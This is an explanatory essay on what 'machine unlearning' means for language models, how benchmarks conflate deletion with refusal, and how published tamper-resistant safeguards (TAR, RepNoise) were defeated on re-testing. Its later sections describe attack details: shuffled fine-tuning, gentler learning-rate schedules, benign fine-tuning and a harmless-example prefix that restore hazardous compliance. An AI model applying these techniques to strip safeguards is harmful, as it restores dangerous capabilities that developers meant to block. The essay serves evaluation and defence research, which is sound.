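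Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, want to reserve the word for this goal. Let D be the training data, F the forget set, and D∖F everything in D except F. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the texts, so retraining on D∖F could produce many slightly different models. Unlearning is exact if the unlearned model Θ′ has the same probability distribution as the retrained model Θ_R:

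L(Θ′) = L(Θ_R),

where L stands for the distribution. Large models rarely allow this, so most researchers settle for an approximate version with a tolerance τ:

Dist(L(Θ′), L(Θ_R)) ≤ τ.

The distance can compare the models' weights or their behaviour. One popular version, borrowed from a theory of data protection called differential privacy, requires that for every set of outcomes S,

Pr[Θ′ ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[Θ_R ∈ S] + δ,

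and that the same holds with the two models swapped. The developer chooses ε and δ, and smaller values are stricter.

Suppose that 20% of retrained models would correctly guess an author's birthplace. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the share among unlearned models must be between 17.2% and 23.1%. A method that kept every model from naming the birthplace would fail, because some retrained models would still guess it.

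### Five other things researchers call unlearning

Yoon, Jun and No find five other uses of the word, which they admit overlap:

| Aim | How the method pursues it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Make certain text improbable | Lower its probability in training | Gradient ascent, NPO |
| Make answers on a subject unreliable | Scramble activations or spread the model's predictions | RMU |
| Change a fact | Train the model on a replacement | Teaching it that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome |
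| Make the model decline | Train it to say "I don't know" | IdkNLL |
| Block the content in a deployed product | Filter prompts or answers and leave the weights alone | A separate filter program |

None of these methods guarantees a match with a retrained model. Most of them also require someone to decide what the model should stop doing, which can't be determined from the training data. A developer who wants a model to forget Stephen King might mean the facts of his life, his novels, quotations from them, or discussion of the films. A request to forget bomb-making could cover only step-by-step instructions, or much of the related chemistry too.

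The same confusion affects how papers use benchmarks. TOFU, a test about invented authors, compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the data to be forgotten. It measures the probability each model assigns to the right answer relative to wrong ones, and uses a statistical test to check whether the two models' results differ. But some later papers use TOFU without the retrained model and count any failure to reproduce the original answers as success.

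MUSE, a benchmark with six criteria, uses both approaches. Its privacy criterion compares the unlearned model with a retrained one, while its memorisation criteria treat less overlap with the original text as better. RWKU, which covers real-world knowledge, has no retrained model. It probes for the knowledge in many ways, including with adversarial prompts, so Yoon, Jun and No regard it as a test of how robustly a method suppresses knowledge.

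WMDP measures whether a model does worse on hazardous subjects, so it is a reasonable test for a capability limit. It is a poor test for a claim of deletion because it doesn't specify any training data to delete.

### How refusing can beat retraining

MUSE measures overlap between two texts with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words they share in the same order. When less overlap counts as better, a model that refuses every question can outscore one that never saw the data.

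Suppose the forget set describes an author with the sentence "She writes historical fiction." A model retrained without that text might guess "She writes crime fiction," which matches three of the four words and so has a ROUGE-L score of 0.75. A model trained to refuse might answer "I cannot discuss this," which scores 0. If a lower score counts as better forgetting, the refusing model ranks above the retrained one, even though the retrained model is by definition a perfect result and the refusing model may still contain everything it learned about the author. If the metric were instead the distance from the retrained model's score, the refusing model would be off by 0.75.

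Tests of this kind can also miss a broader skill that the model gained from the forget set. Yoon, Jun and No imagine a developer who trained a model on another company's mathematical solutions without permission and now has to unlearn them. If the model declines to solve the original problems, it passes the test, even if it has kept all the mathematical ability it gained. A model retrained without the solutions would lack whatever ability depended on them. They also cite experiments on a similar problem, in which the forget set consisted entirely of poisoned data, which attackers plant to corrupt a model. Existing unlearning methods often failed to undo the corruption.

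These examples show that the mismatch occurs in prominent benchmarks and in papers that use them, but not how common it is. Neither Triantafillou and colleagues nor Yoon, Jun and No counted how many papers claim deletion but test only whether the model stops outputting the information.

### Removing examples or removing a subject

Triantafillou and colleagues draw a different distinction. They use *untraining* to mean removing the effect of the particular examples in the forget set, and *unlearning* to mean removing the whole concept or behaviour those examples represent. If D is the training data, S is the forget set, and S_full is every example of the concept in D, then untraining should produce a model that matches one trained on D∖S, and unlearning should match one trained on D∖S_full.

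Untraining and unlearning have different effects on a model that has learned to classify shapes from many circles and a few stars. Suppose the forget set contains two circles and one star. After perfect untraining, the model still recognises circles, because it could have learned them from the ones that remain, but it gets the forgotten star wrong. After perfect unlearning, it gets all circles and stars wrong.

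Dangerous knowledge is usually more like the circles. Suppose a forget set contains 100 virology papers, and thousands of other texts in the training data cover the same material. A model retrained without the 100 papers would know virology about as well as before, so untraining them correctly would change almost nothing. A method could therefore satisfy Yoon, Jun and No's definition and leave the model about as dangerous as before.

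A test designed for one goal can mislead researchers who use it for the other. Privacy researchers often use membership inference attacks to test whether a given text was in the training data. If the attack fails on the forget set, the effect of those texts may well be gone, but the model could have learned the same subject from other texts. Triantafillou and colleagues also cite experiments on corrupted training data in which methods built for untraining failed catastrophically when the forget set contained only some of the corrupted examples.

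Both teams want to end the confusion, but they reserve "unlearning" for different things. Yoon, Jun and No use it for what Triantafillou and colleagues call "untraining". So even when a paper uses the word carefully, a reader has to find out which model the paper treats as its ideal result to know what the word means.

The broader definition is also limited, because some skills have no meaningful S_full. Triantafillou and colleagues cite detecting edges in images, which a model can learn from so many different examples that no particular subset is the natural one to leave out. They exclude such general capabilities from their definition. General reasoning seems to be a similar case.

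### When suppression is enough

A safety team wants to keep people from getting dangerous help, so it may not care whether its model matches a retrained one. Retraining equivalence can be too weak for that purpose, as with the 100 virology papers. It can also be too strong, because if the forget set improved some harmless skill, an equivalent model has to lose that improvement, even though a safety team would be glad to keep it.

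Yoon, Jun and No agree that if the goal is only to control a model's outputs, it is often enough for the model not to disclose something. Deeb and Roger also concede that safety does not strictly require removing information, because making it hard to reach may be enough. They still prefer removal because resistance to jailbreaks is difficult to measure directly and researchers have tended to overestimate it.

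Suppressing a capability is a legitimate goal, and a method that openly pursues it shouldn't count as a failure for not removing the capability. How strong the suppression has to be depends on whether attackers can change the model's weights or only send prompts.

Researchers could also keep "unlearning" as an umbrella term and add qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning". Yoon, Jun and No consider this a reasonable compromise if each term has its own standard of evidence. That seems more realistic than persuading the field to give up a popular word.

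### Reading one paper closely

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) starts from the need for "excising hazardous operational capabilities" without harming legitimate science. The abstract reports strong separation between hazardous and harmless uses and durable resistance to relearning, but the results only partly support these claims.

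The main version of the method trains an adapter by gradient ascent on texts about cyberattacks, but limits what the adapter can respond to. Ronchetti first runs harmless technical questions through the model and finds the main directions along which their activations lie. If V holds these directions as columns and h is the activation entering a table of weights W, the output becomes

Wh + BA(I − VVᵀ)h,

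apart from a scaling factor. The term in brackets deletes the part of h that lies along the harmless directions before the adapter, BA, acts on it.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and harmless questions used only the first. Removing the first number turns a harmless activation of (1, 0) into (0, 0), so the adapter adds nothing. A hazardous activation of (0.8, 0.6) becomes (0, 0.6), which the adapter can still use to change the answer. The protection is exact only for activations that lie entirely along the removed directions. In the main experiments, these directions cover 95% of the average squared size of the harmless activations, so the adapter can still act on the remaining 5%.

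The most striking result is for Qwen3.5-4B, whose compliance with hazardous requests fell by 91.4% in relative terms, from 17.9% to 1.5% of 519 held-out requests (93 to 8). Another measurement, apparently on the same requests, shows a drop from 22.5% to 3.9%, a relative reduction of 83%. Both measurements show a large change in the model's behaviour.

Its knowledge hardly changed. Accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell from 49.32% to 48.01%, or about 26 fewer correct answers out of 1,987. The table gives results before and after the intervention for all four models Ronchetti tested.

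| Model | Complied with hazardous requests | Complied with harmless requests | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5% → 3.9% | 100% → 100% | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6% → 23.3% | 100% → 100% | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8% → 99.6% | 100% → 100% | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0% → 66.9% | 99.6% → 99.8% | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% |

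Only Granite lost much of its WMDP score, and it also lost 20 points on MMLU. Yet its score for harmless requests rose slightly. Ronchetti calls that score "accuracy", but it measures how often the model answers instead of refusing, whether or not the answer is good, so it can't show that a model has kept its scientific competence.

SmolLM3 almost never refused hazardous requests to begin with, and the method didn't make it start. Ronchetti infers that the method works by pushing a model towards refusals it already tends to give. The paper's limitations section accordingly states that the intervention mainly steers the model towards refusing, and doesn't erase the hazardous facts. Another result fits this reading. When Ronchetti put one harmless question and answer in front of each hazardous request, the altered Qwen's compliance rose from 1.5% to 15.8%, close to the 17.9% of the original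 model without the extra text. (The same trick raised the original model's compliance to 37.4%.)

As a control, the experiments included an adapter trained without the protection for harmless directions. It complied with 4.2% of the plain hazardous requests, more than the protected version did, but with at most 0.6% of hazardous requests that followed harmless examples. Averaged over the four kinds of prompt, the control complied with 1.25% and the protected version with 9.97%. Ronchetti thinks the control had lost some of its ability to process the harmless examples. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't show it, because both versions kept complying with harmless requests and the measure doesn't cover the quality of their answers.

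The claim about relearning is the weakest. Ronchetti fine-tuned the altered model on hazardous text for 100 steps and saw no recovery in its WMDP score, whereas the control regained half of its loss within 30 steps. But the altered model had lost only about one point, so it had almost nothing to recover, and Ronchetti acknowledges how narrow the margin is. The alteration had instead changed the model's willingness to answer, which the relearning test didn't measure.

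Ronchetti's limitations section is thus a better guide to the result than the abstract. The method makes some small models refuse hazardous requests more often while still answering harmless ones. Testing on held-out requests makes this result credible. The method could be useful in a deployed product, but it suppresses a behaviour and leaves the capability largely intact.

### Durable safeguards that failed a second test

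A paper whose numbers are all accurate can still overstate its results if its tests were too narrow. The best-documented cases, TAR and RepNoise, are from 2024. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* presented TAR, which simulates attacks during unlearning, as the first method robust under the red-teaming its developers considered. RepNoise pushes a model's activations on harmful questions towards random noise, so that later fine-tuning shouldn't bring the harmful answers back.

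Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated the tests on the two teams' released models, mostly using the kinds of attack that each team claimed its models could withstand.

In the original attack on RepNoise, the first team presented the fine-tuning examples in a fixed order. Qi and colleagues changed only this, shuffling the examples, and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one. Without shuffling, they reproduced the published result.

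TAR's results also varied by chance from run to run. The protected model scored about 25% on WMDP biology before any attack. Its developers had reported that two of three fine-tuning attacks failed completely and that the third raised the score to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, and the best run of each exceeded 60%, close to the original model's score.

The first steps of fine-tuning produced extremely large gradients, which probably made some attacks fail by damaging the model before it could relearn anything. Raising the learning rate gradually over 100 steps instead of 30, and lowering it again later, largely avoided the problem. With this schedule, fine-tuning restored most of the score every time, so TAR's protection seems to have depended on attackers training the model badly.

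The safeguard in an earlier version of TAR failed even without fine-tuning. The model's biology score rose from about 25% to over 45% when the team put the questions in its usual chat format and took the answers from the text it wrote. The later version didn't have this weakness, but it had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

Qi and colleagues then tested whether the two methods had removed any information. When they fine-tuned the TAR model only on its retain set, its score on hazardous biology largely recovered. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples was enough to bring back many of the harmful answers. This training is unlikely to have retaught the harmful material, since the examples weren't about it. Qi and colleagues therefore advised caution in describing any such method as "unlearning" or "forgetting".

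They also criticise how the TAR team summarised its results. The team tested 28 "adversaries" and reported the average in its main table. In the biology tests, 20 of these were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings. An average also hides the result of the most successful attack, which matters most because an attacker needs only one method that works. If 27 attacks left a model at 25% and one brought it to 60%, the average would be 26.25%.

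The number of fine-tuning steps that a safeguard survived can be misleading in the same way. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* claims resistance to hundreds of steps in its published abstract, and Qi and colleagues also cite a claim of up to 5,000. Their own attacks used 1,000 steps, and the learning-rate schedule and the order of the examples mattered more than the number of steps. They suggest household safe ratings as a better model for such claims. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, and it doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts.

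Qi and colleagues studied only two methods, and they acknowledge that both may still make attacks harder. Their results are also weak evidence about later methods. But the range of possible attacks hasn't shrunk. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a more recent paper, argues that resistance to fine-tuning is too narrow a standard, because someone who runs an open-weight model can often get around a safeguard with less effort by manipulating the model's prompts or internal states.

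In a footnote to *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger writes that he and Deeb couldn't reproduce the results of a paper that claimed to have an unlearning method with some resistance to fine-tuning. He adds that the method closely resembles one that fails when the attacker chooses a better learning rate. The failed reproduction is weak evidence against that paper's method, because the footnote gives no details of the attempt and a mistake on either side could have caused the failure.

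Critics of unlearning can also report mistaken results. In an early version of their paper, Deeb and Roger reported that retraining also recovered the birth years of invented people. A reviewer's question about duplicate names led to the discovery that some names appeared in the dataset more than once with different birthdays. This error had made unlearning look less effective than it was. After Deeb and Roger corrected it, retraining could no longer recover most of the information for two of the three unlearning methods. They explain the error in an appendix.

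### Questions to put to a paper

It is fair to call a method's name jargon when it implies more than the method's tests can show. A reader can check any paper for this by asking five questions.

- **What does it promise?** Deeb and Roger ask researchers to state whether a method removes information or only makes it harder to reach. If the abstract speaks of removal and the limitations section speaks of refusal, the narrower claim is the one to judge.

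- **What is the baseline?** Comparing a model with its earlier self can show that it does worse, but a claim of deletion needs a model trained without the data. If that costs too much, Yoon, Jun and No suggest a retraining experiment on a smaller scale, or a version of the model saved before the data came in. The paper should state how far the substitute can stand in for the real thing.

- **Do the results come from held-out data?** The effects that Vanagas and colleagues measured shrank considerably on new questions. It also helps to know whether the researchers tried the method on knowledge from pretraining or only on recently taught facts.

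- **How much retraining did it survive?** The answer should include the training material, the settings and the number of repeated runs, and it should give the best attack as well as the average. The retraining has to target whatever the method changed, and a control model should get the same training.

- **What else did the model lose?** Besides an overall MMLU score, the paper should report scores on neighbouring subjects and the quality of the model's answers to harmless requests. For a model that customers will adapt, it should also test whether the model can still learn harmless new tasks.
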